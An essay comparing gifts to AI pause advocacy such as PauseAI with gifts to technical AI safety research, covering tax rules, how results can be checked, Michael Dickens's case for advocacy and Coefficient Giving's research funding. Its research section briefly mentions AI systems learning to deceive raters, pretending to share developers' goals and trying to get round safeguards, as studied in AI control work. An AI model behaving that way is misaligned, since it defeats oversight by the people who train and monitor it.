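Much of the money set aside for AI safety cannot easily go to a 501(c)(4). An American private foundation pays a penalty tax if it spends money on lobbying or makes a grant earmarked for it. It can give general support to a charity that lobbies, as long as it doesn't earmark the money for lobbying. It can also fund a 501(c)(4)'s charitable work, but it must then investigate the group beforehand, sign an agreement restricting how the money is used, collect reports and report the grant to the IRS. Most foundations would rather give to a charity and avoid this paperwork.

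Donor-advised funds have a similar problem. A donor pays into an account held by a charity, takes the tax deduction at once, and later recommends where the money should go. Because the donor has already taken a deduction for a charitable gift, the charity has to make sure the money goes to charitable use. Most of these charities refuse to fund 501(c)(4)s, and employers that match their staff's donations usually do the same.

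Coefficient Giving has more freedom than an ordinary foundation. In August 2024 it gave $3 million to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a 501(c)(4), but that grant looks like an exception. People who advise donors on political giving think the obstacle to more such grants is reputation, since a funder that works with AI companies and politicians of both parties may not want to be publicly linked to a fight with any of them.

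Some argue that individuals should give to 501(c)(4)s because institutions can't or won't. This is a good argument for funding lobbying groups, but it works less well for PauseAI US, which any foundation or donor-advised fund could support without special paperwork. Its trouble raising money must have some other cause. Funders may dislike protest, doubt that a pause is achievable, or think other groups would use the money better. The case for giving to PauseAI US therefore depends on whether a donor thinks these funders are mistaken, rather than on the group's tax status.

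### Donors in the Netherlands, Britain and elsewhere

PauseAI, the international federation, is a Dutch foundation, not a 501(c)(3) or 501(c)(4). PauseAI says it has had ANBI status, the Dutch tax status for charities, since it was founded. An ANBI must serve the public interest, not seek profit, and publish information about its finances and plans. In return, it pays no tax on the gifts it receives, and Dutch taxpayers can deduct them. Donors can deduct ordinary gifts only to the extent that their total for the year exceeds 1% of income. This threshold does not apply if the donor commits in writing to give a fixed amount every year for at least five years.

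Dutch charitable status gives most foreign donors no tax benefit. Americans generally cannot deduct gifts to foreign charities, so an American who wants to deduct a gift to a pause campaign would normally give to PauseAI US or to an American charity willing to pass the money on. British donors lost tax relief on gifts to EU charities in April 2024. Donors in other EU countries can sometimes claim relief if their own tax office accepts that the Dutch foundation resembles a domestic charity.

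A charity in England and Wales may campaign for a change in the law if this serves its charitable purpose, and the law sets no fixed limit on the share of its budget it may spend on campaigning. But changing the law cannot be its purpose, and it cannot support a party or candidate. A group that exists only to win a treaty would therefore struggle to register as a charity, while one that exists to educate the public about AI might succeed and then campaign as part of that work.

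Under the UK's Gift Aid scheme, a registered charity can claim an extra 25p from the government for every £1 that a UK taxpayer gives, and donors who pay higher rates of tax can claim some relief for themselves. A campaign group without charitable status does not get the extra 25p, but it has fewer restrictions. Any organisation that spends above a certain amount on influencing voters before an election must still register with the Electoral Commission.

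### What the same gift costs

The charitable deduction lowers the cost of a gift for Americans with high incomes, but two rules that took effect in 2026 made it less generous. Donors who itemise can no longer deduct the first 0.5% of their income that they give to charity each year. For those in the top tax bracket, each dollar beyond that saves at most 35 cents of federal tax.

Suppose someone with an income of $5 million gives $1 million in cash to a research charity.

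1. The first 0.5% of income, $25,000, earns no deduction.
2. The remaining $975,000 is deductible.
3. At 35%, the deduction saves $341,250 in tax.
4. The gift therefore costs the donor $658,750.

The same person could give $658,750 to a 501(c)(4), with no deduction, and be exactly as well off. In general, if X is the gift to charity, F is 0.5% of income and r is the rate at which the deduction saves tax, the gift of equal cost is

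X − (X − F) × r

State taxes can lower that figure further, because some states also allow a deduction.

The choice is then between $1 million for research and $658,750 for lobbying, so lobbying has to achieve at least 1.52 times as much per dollar to be the better gift. The deduction won't change the choice of a donor who thinks political work is five or ten times as effective, but it could for the many donors who think the two are close. It doesn't affect the choice between a research charity and PauseAI US, since gifts to both are deductible.

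A smaller gift can cost the donor the same whether it goes to a charity or to a 501(c)(4). If an engineer with an income of $3 million gives $15,000 to charity, and nothing else that year, none of it is deductible because it doesn't exceed 0.5% of income. But that threshold applies to the year's total charitable gifts. If the engineer has already given $15,000 to other charities, the next $15,000 is fully deductible and costs only $9,750.

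Most Americans have much lower incomes and don't itemise their deductions. From 2026 they can deduct up to $1,000 of cash gifts to charity, or $2,000 for a married couple, without the 0.5% rule. On a gift of $200, this saves perhaps $24 or $44, depending on the donor's tax bracket, which is unlikely to affect anyone's decision about whether to fund protest.

Shares that have risen in value complicate the calculation, and they matter in this field because many potential donors work for technology companies. The donor with $5 million of income might also own $1 million of publicly traded shares that cost almost nothing many years ago. Selling them would trigger about $238,000 in federal tax on the gain, at 23.8%, leaving $762,000 to spend. Giving them to a charity avoids that tax and still earns a deduction for their full value. The donor gives up $762,000 but saves $341,250 through the deduction,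 so the gift costs $420,750.

A 501(c)(4) can also accept shares, and the donor pays no tax on the gain but gets no deduction. For the same personal cost of $420,750, the donor could give shares worth about $552,000. If the group takes only cash, the donor has to sell the shares and pay tax on the gain first, so the group gets $420,750.

| Gift to charity | Equal-cost gift to a 501(c)(4) | How much more each dollar must achieve there |
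|---|---|---|
| $1 million in cash | $658,750 | 1.52 times |
| $15,000 in cash, with no other gifts that year | $15,000 | No more |
| $15,000 in cash, after $15,000 to other charities | $9,750 | 1.54 times |
| $1 million in shares, if the group accepts shares | About $552,000 in shares | 1.81 times |
| $1 million in shares, if the group takes only cash | $420,750 | 2.38 times |

These figures assume the shares were held for more than a year and leave out state taxes, so anyone giving on this scale should have an accountant check them. But the more a donor's shares have gained, the more it costs to choose a lobbying group over a charity.

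### What a donor can check afterwards

Technical research produces work that outsiders can check. In a newsletter, Coefficient Giving highlighted several papers from programmes it supports that had been presented at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Reviewers with no stake in the grant had selected the papers for the conference. A donor can read such papers and find out whether other researchers use the results. A paper usually takes between several months and two years to appear, though software may be available sooner.

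FAR.AI gave its donors some targets that anyone can count. It planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, train at least 20 fellows annually and hold three workshops a year instead of two. Its goals for 2028 are harder to judge. They include three to five "major technical breakthroughs" and getting leading AI companies to adopt safety standards. FAR.AI doesn't define a breakthrough in its announcement, and the people best placed to recognise one will often be colleagues or competitors of those who claim it.

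The results of training people take longer to measure than research papers do. BlueDot can report within weeks how many people finished a course, but it takes at least a year or two to see how many found jobs in AI safety, and longer to see whether they do those jobs well. Some would have entered the field without the course.

Advocacy groups can show results faster than technical researchers can. They can count the people at a march, the politicians a chapter met last month, and the growth in their membership. These numbers are weaker evidence than a published paper because nobody reviews them and they are easy to inflate. A politician may agree to a meeting only out of politeness, and a volunteer who joins an online group may never come back.

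PauseAI's policy plan for 2026 lists seven kinds of activity, including growing its community of volunteers, organising protests and informing the public through social media, but gives no number or date for any of them. The foundation publishes lists of its protests and media appearances, which show donors that it has been active. Donors would learn more from retention figures, such as how many new volunteers are still active after six months.

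Votes and laws are better evidence of an advocacy group's influence than meetings are. In one respect they are also better than any evidence research can offer, because a law is public, has a date and can be enforced in court, whereas a paper may describe a method that no company ever uses. But a law can take years to pass, and a treaty can take longer. By the time a law passes, dozens of groups will have pushed for it, and each will be tempted to claim the credit. The politicians who changed their minds may prefer not to say who persuaded them. Lobbying is especially hard to judge from outside because the important conversations are private.

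The effect of either kind of gift is hard to measure. Campos and Schiff point out that extinction happens at most once, so nobody can learn from repeated cases which precautions work. If no catastrophe comes, it will still be hard to tell whether any particular grant helped prevent it. Environmental groups can measure carbon dioxide or the water quality of a river, but funders of AI safety have to rely on indirect signs, and which signs they look for depends on what they already believe. A funder who thinks the technical problem is nearly solved will be impressed by papers, while one who thinks it is hopeless on the present schedule will be more impressed by a crowd protesting outside an AI company.

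The value of a gift also depends on what would have happened without it. In an example from Campos and Schiff, a researcher called Alice gets a grant to work on a problem that ten other teams are also working on. Her paper may be excellent, but if another team would soon have found the same result, the grant achieved very little. By this reasoning, a gift to a crowded area of research can produce many publications and hardly any benefit. A small campaign may have less competition. If PauseAI had not organised its London march, there probably would not have been one that month. The gift therefore plausibly caused the march, though it is less plausible that the march changed a policy.

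Research grants can also do harm, and it can stay unclear for years whether they did. Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI. Critics say the money helped the company speed up AI development. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some influence over how the company treated safety. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs meeting places and websites for people who work on AI safety, closed one of its main programmes because it couldn't tell whether the programme was making things better or worse, even though it knew far more about the results than an outside donor could.

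A donor who insists on seeing results within a year will usually find research easier to support than advocacy, because papers and trained people look more like results than meetings do. That preference could explain some of the funding gap, but it is a poor reason for it. A finished paper is still several steps away from a safer AI system, and a donor has to judge those steps much as they would judge the steps between a protest and a law.

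## The case for funding public advocacy

Among people who aren't raising money for advocacy, Michael Dickens has perhaps made the fullest case for it, in *AI safety landscape and strategic gap*. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to effective altruism, commissioned the work in 2025, though the views are his own. Dickens also donates to AI-risk groups. PauseAI US was his main recipient in 2024, and he planned to give it $40,000 in 2025.

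### Why Dickens funds advocates

Dickens set technical safety research aside early. AI companies and philanthropists already pay for a lot of it, and several grantmakers look for neglected research ideas, so he doubted he would find one they had missed. He thought policy research was also much better supplied than advocacy. He cited Jason Green-Lowe, who ran an advocacy group in Washington and estimated from LinkedIn profiles that there are three governance researchers for every governance advocate.

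Rethink Priorities wrote in the report's summary that work on getting safety ideas adopted receives less than 10% as much money as research. In the main text, Dickens says he made no serious attempt to measure how much work goes into each, so the 10% figure is a guess, though the grant records leave little doubt that research gets far more money.

Dickens had tried to quantify the choice in 2024. His model treats a donation like a vote, which changes the result only if the count would otherwise be tied. A gift to technical research prevents a catastrophe only if total spending would otherwise have fallen just short of what a solution costs. He guessed that a solution would cost about $100 billion and that the world would spend about $1 billion. If he were sure of both numbers, another donation would be pointless. But each could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, so there is some chance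 that spending will be close to the cost of a solution.

An invented example shows how large that chance might be. Suppose the powers of ten in each guess follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of one power of ten for the cost and half a power for the spending. The two guesses are a factor of 100 apart, which is two powers of ten. The chance that spending reaches the cost is then

Φ(−2 / √(1² + 0.5²)) ≈ 0.04

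where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the number in brackets. A gap that looks hopeless still leaves about a 4% chance that researchers will have enough money.

With his own inputs, Dickens found policy work about three times as cost-effective as technical research. Somewhat more pessimistic inputs raised the ratio above 1,000, while research came out ahead if the chance of solving the problem without government action was close to even. The model can't settle the matter because its results vary so widely with inputs nobody can measure. Dickens also admitted that he had chosen policy before he built the model and would have adjusted it if the result had contradicted that choice. The model is still useful for locating the disagreement, which is over how likely researchers are to succeed in time. Donors should fund the researchers if they think the chance is fair, and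 look elsewhere if they think the researchers are far from succeeding.

By late 2025 his priorities had hardly changed, but some of his reasons had. In 2024 he had only guessed that protests work. The following spring he reviewed the studies and became fairly confident that large peaceful protests help, though less so about small ones like PauseAI's. He was also more confident that a pause was the best policy, because it would leave time for problems other than loss of control, such as how advanced AI might treat animals. He had come to value PauseAI US's letter-writing campaigns, which he thought might be its most important work. In May 2025, for example, the group had asked supporters to write to Congress against a proposed ten-year moratorium on AI regulation. He counted it slightly against the group that a year of protests had produced no big visible effect.

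Dickens's 2025 report recommends talking to policymakers and drafting legislation, and places peaceful protest among the runners-up. He based that ranking partly on a very rough calculation. He still gave to PauseAI US because he found it hard to tell which lobbying groups were good. PauseAI US ran protests and letter campaigns that hardly anyone else in the country was running, and he believed no grantmaker was supporting it. A donor who shares his premises could reasonably choose ControlAI instead, which was his tentative favourite among the groups whose donors get no tax deduction.

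Dickens doesn't claim much certainty about any of this. He spent three months on the report, has no background in policy, and spent an hour on some questions that could have filled a doctoral thesis. He also doesn't expect a pause campaign to succeed. He puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 50% and calls campaigning for a global ban a bad plan, but less bad than the others he has heard.

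### Safety methods that companies can ignore

Safety research reduces risk only when someone uses it. AI companies can read about a better safety method and not adopt it, because in most cases no law requires them to. According to the summary of Dickens's report, this is a main reason to fund people who turn research into enforceable rules.

Companies can drop the safety promises they make. Dickens wants a law that makes a company's published safety policy binding, because companies have in the past deleted requirements they failed to meet. In 2024 he also pointed to OpenAI's promise to spend 20% of its computing power on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A year after the promise, the heads of the alignment team complained that they had never received the computing power.

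Competition makes such promises hard to keep even for a company that means them. In a hypothetical case, two rivals each decide whether to adopt a safety method that slows their releases. If neither adopts it, each makes $10 billion. If both do, each makes $9 billion. If only one does, it loses customers and makes $6 billion, while its rival makes $12 billion. Each company also values the lower risk of disaster at $1.5 billion for every company that adopts the method.

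| | The company adopts the method | The company skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Its rival adopts | $9 billion + $3 billion = $12 billion | $12 billion + $1.5 billion = $13.5 billion |
| Its rival skips it | $6 billion + $1.5 billion = $7.5 billion | $10 billion |

The company makes more money by skipping the method, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip it and get $10 billion each, when they would each get $12 billion if both adopted it. A law that binds both companies solves the problem. Countries that compete over AI face the same problem, which is why PauseAI asks for a treaty. Da Rui and Fournes agree that pausing alone is not a long-term solution.

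The argument is weaker for methods that cost little or improve the product, because companies adopt those without a law. Safety-minded researchers at OpenAI developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to steer its training. The industry adopted the method because it made chatbots more useful. Dickens isn't sure that the method reduces the risk of extinction.

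A law can also only require methods that exist, so for most safety rules, advocates need researchers to develop methods worth requiring. A pause is different, since a company can stop training a model without any new invention. But a donor who accepts all this may still prefer to fund lawyers who draft bills than to fund marches. Dickens says very few people are doing that drafting.

### Politicians who agree but do not act

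PauseAI argues that politicians may not act on expert advice without public pressure. Da Rui and Fournes imagine a member of the European Parliament who is convinced by an excellent briefing from a policy expert but does nothing. To act, she would have to fight an industry that her own government is courting for investment, and none of her voters have written to her about AI. If they had been writing for six months, the same briefing would give her something she could defend to her colleagues.

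PauseAI gives an example from its Brussels conference in February 2026, where it says Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with its position and asked for more public support. In its summary, PauseAI goes further and says she cannot act without that support, which is not quite what she is reported to have said. Only PauseAI's account of the conversation is public. This is a single anecdote, though the behaviour it describes is fairly common in politics.

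Other cases suggest that politicians will take some steps without pressure from voters. After the same conference, according to da Rui and Fournes, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through Parliament, suggested extending the rules for general-purpose models to restrict development beyond certain levels of capability. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* credits a three-person team at ControlAI with persuading more than a hundred British parliamentarians from different parties to back AI safety measures publicly. But suggestions and signatures demand little of a politician, and PauseAI's claim is about the harder steps that come later, when industry lobbyists push back.

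Da Rui and Fournes list five conditions that they think an international pause requires, and they claim to supply three of them.

| Condition | Who is expected to supply it |
|---|---|
| A public mandate visible enough that leaders gain politically by signing | PauseAI |
| Agreement among elites that pausing is the responsible position | Mostly experts and policy organisations |
| Enough political will in several major powers to make refusal unattractive | PauseAI |
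| A technical and legal framework that is ready to use | Mostly policy organisations |
| The ability to turn a triggering event into political action | PauseAI |

If a pause needs all five conditions, the next donation does the most good where the chance of success is lowest. If the two conditions left to others each have a 50% chance of being met, PauseAI's three each have a 20% chance, and all five are independent, the chance of a pause is 0.5² × 0.2³, or 0.2%. Raising one of PauseAI's conditions from 20% to 30% lifts the total to 0.3%, while the same ten-point gain in one of the others lifts it only to 0.24%. These numbers are invented, but they show why PauseAI can call its work the best use of money even though a pause remains unlikely. In practice the conditions aren't independent, because a large public movement could also change what experts and officials are willing to say.

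PauseAI's claim to supply political will in the major powers is the hardest to believe. Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that it has no organised presence in Asia, and in the United States the established group is PauseAI US, with which it has fallen out. These gaps include the two countries that lead in AI. Da Rui and Fournes want to use new money to build chapters in Asia, but organising citizens to press the Chinese government is very different from organising them in France. Dickens did not feel able to recommend any advocacy in China, partly because the authorities distrust foreign funders and grassroots groups.

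The international moratorium on human cloning complicates this argument because, as Da Rui and Fournes concede, it came about without a strong political constituency. They answer that AI has far more money and national ambition behind it, so governments won't stop unless voters push them. That is plausible, but it also means a movement for an AI pause would have to be much stronger than anything the cloning ban needed.

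### Building before a crisis

PauseAI argues that donors should give now because a crisis can bring a surge of public participation, which only a prepared movement can use. Da Rui and Fournes call this surge a "moment of the whirlwind", a term from the writers Mark and Paul Engler.

Money can't give a group that readiness in a week. Da Rui and Fournes cite the sociologist Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. All the applicants believed in the cause, and those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in having friends who were going and some experience of organising, rather than in how strongly they felt. If that carries over to AI, a frightening incident will worry many people, but few will take part unless local groups already exist to bring them in.

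They also expect a pause to become harder to win each year. Governments are putting AI into public services and defence, which will make it harder for them to act against the companies that supply it. The industry's lobby is growing, and political parties are starting to promise an AI boom.

Dickens reaches the same conclusion by considering how little time may be left. He puts the chance that AI will radically transform society within five years between 25% and 75%, but thinks most safety work is most useful over two decades or more. He argues that work that could help within a few years would be neglected even if the chance of having so little time were only 10%. Talking to legislators and organising citizens can have an effect in that time, but building an academic consensus on AI policy probably can't.

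Events in 2026 partly tested this argument. PauseAI had built a first version of a rapid-response system and used it once, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos. Some volunteers said the message it sent helped them understand the news and explain it to others, which is a modest result. Public concern then jumped after the attack on Hugging Face, at which point PauseAI had only enough money to last until October. The 2026 essay *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* describes a brief period of attention that year during which policymakers were still worrying about the wrong risks.

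PauseAI's supporters can say they had warned that a chance like this would come before anyone had funded the organisation to use it. Nobody knows what a larger PauseAI would have achieved that summer. But the timing argument assumes only that more crises will come, even if nobody can predict exactly when, and two within a few months make that easy to believe.

### Elmore's case for going to the public

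In *Holly Elmore*, a short profile by the Future of Life Institute, Elmore says that after the open letter of 2023 she saw an approach she could take that nobody was trying. That year she argued that the AI safety field was still working quietly inside companies and governments out of habit. In her view, only that kind of work could succeed when most people thought AI risk was science fiction, but ChatGPT had changed that and the field hadn't changed its methods.

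She thought public pressure would help the insiders too. She gave the example of the Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR. At the time, it depended on AI companies for access to their models and had to worry that they might refuse. If enough voters were alarmed, the companies might beg for independent tests to reassure them.

She also saw the slowness of regulation as an advantage. American environmental law requires agencies to assess the effects of certain projects in advance. She cited estimates that these federal assessments take 3.4 years on average and cost agencies $1 billion a year. Someone who fears disaster within five years would welcome such a delay. But a similar rule for AI could also delay harmless systems, which people who doubt the danger would consider a drawback.

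Elmore argued that "Pause AI" suits a campaign because it is hard to misunderstand. Officials can satisfy a demand to "regulate AI" in dozens of ways, some of them useless, and few members of the public know what "align AI" means. A pause would also shift the burden of proof from critics, who now have to show that a system is dangerous, to companies, which would have to show that it was safe before building it.

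She could point to support in the polls. After the open letter, YouGov found that between 58% and 61% of Americans favoured a pause, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities repeated the poll and got 51%, which was still a majority but not a very solid one. She worried most that AI risk would become a partisan issue. If Donald Trump called for a pause, she wrote, his opponents might turn against the idea overnight.

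Elmore criticizes safety researchers who work at AI companies more harshly than most advocates do. When Joe Carlsmith left Coefficient Giving for Anthropic in late 2025, she called him a "sellout", according to *The moral critic of the AI industry*. She objects partly because she thinks most people find it hard to believe a technology is deadly when those who say so are helping to build it. A donor who agrees has a reason to fund campaigners over research inside the companies, but her criticism doesn't apply to research at independent institutes.

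Supporters of public advocacy disagree about what to tell people. Dickens wants campaigners to talk about extinction, because that is what they believe and because talk of AI's general importance has encouraged people to race to build it. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* accepts that this works on parliamentarians but recommends opening with something closer to people's own lives when addressing the public. PauseAI has also tried this approach, with a campaign called "AI is not just coming for your job". Its French chapter recruited six partner organisations, held three demonstrations and estimates that supporters sent more than 1,000 emails to decision-makers. In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Hoes and Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about immediate harms. Campaigners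 who talk about extinction therefore need not fear distracting people from job losses or fraud. However, the experiments measured worry, and campaigns also need people to act.

### Whether public opinion can move governments

Many people in AI safety doubt that ordinary voters can affect a decision this technical and this valuable to industry. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* makes a mild version of this point. It calls the assumption that better-informed people would care more about AI safety reasonable but limited. As an alternative, it suggests taking governments' level of interest as given and designing safety policies that also serve their existing goals.

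Dickens writes that a lack of public support isn't holding back efforts to persuade policymakers, because AI regulation is already popular, while PauseAI says public support is what's missing. Both can be right, because people can agree with a policy without caring much about it. Most people will tell a pollster that AI should slow down, but even after concern jumped in 2026, American voters ranked AI well down their list of issues. Politicians can safely ignore majority opinion on an issue that voters won't be thinking about on election day.

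80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do the most good with their careers, thinks a government that cared enough could easily restrict AI development. Only a few thousand people know how to build the most advanced AI, and they need tens of billions of dollars' worth of machines, which come from a handful of factories and sit in huge buildings at known addresses. But 80,000 Hours estimates that AI risk would have to become the country's first priority, or perhaps its second or third.

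It also cites surveys in which more than 90% of congressional staff said that a visit or personalised email from a constituent would help sway an undecided member. These are the staff's own impressions, and they apply only to undecided members, who are easier to find on a new issue like AI than on an old one like abortion.

PauseAI's Activoice tool lets supporters send a personalised email to a politician in less than a minute. Da Rui and Fournes argue that politicians judge such messages by their number and the commitment behind them, rather than by how well they are written. But 80,000 Hours warns that form letters count for much less than letters people write themselves, and that a message an AI has sent on someone's behalf is no sign that they care. Because an email that takes a minute doesn't show much commitment, the thousands of emails PauseAI counts are probably worth less than the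 meetings its volunteers hold, and a donor should ask about the meetings first.

Popular support also doesn't guarantee that a bill becomes law. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for the most powerful AI models. One poll found that 2.5 times as many voters supported the bill as opposed it, but the governor vetoed it. Dickens takes the near miss as a sign that success is within reach. Yet general approval wasn't enough to make a veto politically risky. That fits PauseAI's account, but it doesn't prove that more organising would have saved the bill.

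### How much money a small group can use

Another doubt is whether the groups could use a lot of money well. Volunteers can run a protest with very little, but a sudden large gift might pay for staff whom nobody knows how to manage, or drive away people who joined because the group was their own project. Until the recent reorganisation, about twenty people shared the leadership of PauseAI, and a different mix of them came to each meeting. Decisions got lost in a sprawling online chat. An early team retreat produced no clear results, and some local groups collapsed when one or two people moved away or got busy.

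Da Rui and Fournes reply that they have dealt with much of this. A small paid team now runs the organisation. Chapters sign a charter and a code of conduct, and use the name under a licence that the head office can withdraw. The organisation aims to grow by having organisers train other organisers, so that the head office doesn't have to hire everyone. They say they have plenty of newcomers and lack only the money to train them.

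The case for funding PauseAI depends partly on the amount. Its three proposed budgets are 1.5, 5 and about 17 times its past average. Nothing in its record suggests it would struggle to spend the smallest, which would mostly keep existing staff in their jobs. The middle budget, about $1 million a year, would pay for posts it has already planned. The largest is $3.5 million, far more than PauseAI has ever managed, and the group only recently began to collect basic figures on how many supporters take part in a campaign. A large funder could reasonably start with the middle budget and release more once PauseAI can show that new volunteers stay.

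The problem hardly affects someone giving $1,000 or even $50,000. Small donors may suit these groups better. Dickens notes that a protest movement funded by big foundations could look fake, as though rich people had hired the crowd. He counts this against large grants for protest and in favour of gifts from individuals.

### How far effective altruist organisations have moved

After the attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, 80,000 Hours published advice for people who fear an AI catastrophe but can't change jobs to work on it. For years it had mostly told readers how to find such jobs. It now asks them to talk candidly to friends and colleagues, post their views online, and write to, call and visit their representatives, following up about every six months, and it suggests starting that week. It says these efforts still count outside the United States and China, because a middle-sized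 country that declared an emergency over AI might lead others to take the danger seriously. If so, PauseAI's European chapters matter more than their distance from the main AI companies suggests.

This is close to Elmore's 2023 position, but with a softer demand. PauseAI wants a treaty that would stop companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, while 80,000 Hours suggests that people who find the idea convincing ask for "pacing the frontier", a phrase the heads of both companies have used in public.

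BlueDot Impact has moved in the same direction. It talked to about 30 people in think tanks, research groups and grassroots campaigns, mainly in Britain, and published its findings as *AI safety needs more public-facing advocacy*. BlueDot trains people for careers in AI safety and has no obvious stake in street protest, so its view carries some weight. But it would benefit from more kinds of work for its graduates, and it tells them there is "enormous space" for more people in advocacy.

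Leaders in the field expressed a similar but less precise view in a survey at the Summit on Existential Security in February 2026, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. They put advocacy, policy and governance at the top of their priorities, an answer that could come from someone who wants more think tanks or someone who wants more marches. The essay argues that additional effort does more good in advocacy than in research, and that the field has been slow to act on its own priorities. Its author admits a personal stake in the question.

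New groups are also appearing. Gates founded Humans in Control in January 2026. The group wants to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 American election and, in the long term, to secure an international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control (Humans in Control, 2026). It used the Effective Altruism Forum to look for volunteers, donors and introductions. Forum readers are now hearing the case for public advocacy from organisations they already trust, but 80,000 Hours mostly asks them for time rather than money.

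## The case for funding technical research

While 80,000 Hours and BlueDot Impact were becoming more open to public advocacy, Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, was spending far more on research. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (mostly the training of new staff) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, more than 580 times what PauseAI spent in its first three years. Anyone arguing for more research funding has to explain why a field with that much money needs it.

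### What Coefficient Giving hopes to buy

In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen justify this spending as a response to a market failure. Companies make money from more capable AI but have comparatively weak commercial reasons to protect everyone else from a rare disaster. Coefficient Giving (2026) considers itself responsible if money could prevent a global catastrophe from AI or biotechnology and nobody provides that money.

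Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) gives two reasons for technical work. The first is that AI agents might be able to do most office work within a few years. If companies and armies come to rely on these agents, somebody has to be able to tell whether an agent has picked up goals that nobody gave it. The second, longer-term reason is that most of today's safety methods assume the system can't completely outsmart its overseers, so they may fail once it can. For example, a system trained on people's ratings might learn to deceive the raters.

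The funder was "far from confident" that any existing method would survive that change. Dickens is about as doubtful, which leads him to fund campaigners instead. A critic of pause campaigns who worked at OpenAI argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that it is unreasonable to treat technical progress as hopeless, because people have repeatedly underestimated science, including on powered flight and feeding the world. That is a fair point, but science can also make AI more powerful sooner than expected, which leaves safety researchers less time.

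Research funding may also achieve more per dollar now that AI has improved. Researchers can now get a real model to pretend to share its developers' goals and test remedies, whereas ten years ago they could only theorise about this behaviour. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving admitted that it had been slow to respond to this change and said it was catching up. The invented example in the background section, where each million spent on research achieved less than the one before, was based on a fixed list of possible projects, but in technical safety research that list has been growing.

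### Time and researchers

Even PauseAI's plan needs researchers, who would have to make training safe before it could resume. A simple model shows how the two kinds of work combine. Let N be the number of safety researchers, T the years left before dangerous systems arrive, P the length of a pause, and W the amount of work that a solution needs, in researcher-years. The researchers finish in time if

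N × (T + P) ≥ W

Suppose a solution needs 12,000 researcher-years of work, and 1,000 researchers have four years to find it. They will complete only 4,000 researcher-years. They could reach 12,000 with an eight-year pause, with three times as many researchers, or with a four-year pause and 1,500 researchers, but no pause would be long enough if nobody did the research.

In this model, 10% more researchers are worth exactly as much as 10% more time, so 100 extra researchers are worth the same as a delay of about five months. If a researcher costs $300,000 a year, 100 of them cost $120 million over four years. A donor should therefore ask whether $120 million of campaigning could delay dangerous AI by five months. Donors who think $12 million would be enough should fund the campaign, while those who think no amount would be enough should fund the researchers.

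The model overstates the benefit of research in one way, because 3,000 people rarely solve a problem three times as fast as 1,000. It also overstates the benefit of a pause, since some experiments may need more capable models than a pause would let anyone train. But it shows why someone who expects a pause should still want some money to go to research early. Researchers take years to train, so if a pause began with too few of them, its first years would be wasted.

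One of Dickens's critics would rather prepare for a later pause, when AI is improving very fast and the danger has become obvious. By then a company would have many copies of a capable system, and if a law stopped it from using them to build a more powerful one, it could have them work on safety instead. This only helps if somebody already knows how to get trustworthy safety research out of an AI.

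### If no pause comes

If the pause campaign fails, as Dickens expects, companies will keep building more powerful systems, and the public will depend on whatever safety methods exist by then and on companies to use them.

The same critic thought that survival might depend on whether executives, at the height of the race, gave 10% or 20% of their AI copies to alignment research. The critic argued that they would be more likely to choose 20% if people they respected cared about it. Dickens replied that this relied on several strong assumptions, including that alignment is fairly easy and that progress will be slow enough for anyone to react. The critic accepted the assumption about speed, but pointed out that the companies already had alignment teams and presumably argued over their budgets.

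Geoffrey Irving takes a gloomier view of the companies and still chose research. He was chief scientist of the British government's AISI before co-founding Resolution, a non-profit that wants much stronger grounds for trusting a safety method than anyone has now. Resolution received Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million. In a summary of an interview with Irving, Reed (2026) calls it alarming that nobody has a strong argument that the companies' plans will work. Irving also told 80,000 Hours that fewer than ten people could probably slow AI down if somebody got them all to agree.

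Some methods would be useful even if alignment fails. Redwood Research pioneered AI control, which aims to limit the damage a model can do even when it is trying to get round its safeguards. Coefficient Giving supported the early work, and AISI now works on the same problem. Research builds up because people outside the original project can improve on its results. A campaign that fails to win a treaty also leaves something behind, mainly trained organisers and contacts, but these are easier to lose when the money runs out.

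Most research still achieves little. EA Funds, which makes grants to small and new projects, expects most early-stage grants to achieve little or nothing, and relies on an occasional large success to make up for the rest. A donor who can fund only one or two projects will therefore probably see no benefit, even if the strategy is sound. Small donors might do better giving through a fund that spreads their money across projects.

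### Tests that a law can refer to

Many proposed AI rules are if-then commitments. For instance, if a model can seriously help someone make a biological weapon, the company must protect it from theft and misuse before releasing it. To enforce such a rule, a regulator needs technical researchers to help develop a test for the ability, a threshold on that test, and a way to check that the protection works.

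Philanthropists have paid for some of the tests that evaluators now use to look for dangerous abilities in leading models before release. Coefficient Giving supported Cybench, a set of hacking tasks built at Stanford University, and LAB-Bench, which tests biological research skills. Coefficient Giving says national AI safety institutes have adopted both. As models improve, they reach the top scores on such tests, so building harder ones requires repeated funding.

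Open Philanthropy treated this kind of research as its own field, called technical AI governance. The field also includes ways to monitor the use of AI chips and to let outsiders inspect a company's work without exposing private data.

The argument is weaker for PauseAI's demand, since a limit on the size of training runs does not require testing what a model can do. However, governments that sign a treaty will want to know whether the others are cheating. Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* lists technology for verifying AI treaties among the gaps for which funders receive no promising applications. A donor who wants a treaty could fund engineers to make it enforceable, which few other donors seem to be doing.

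### What automated researchers change

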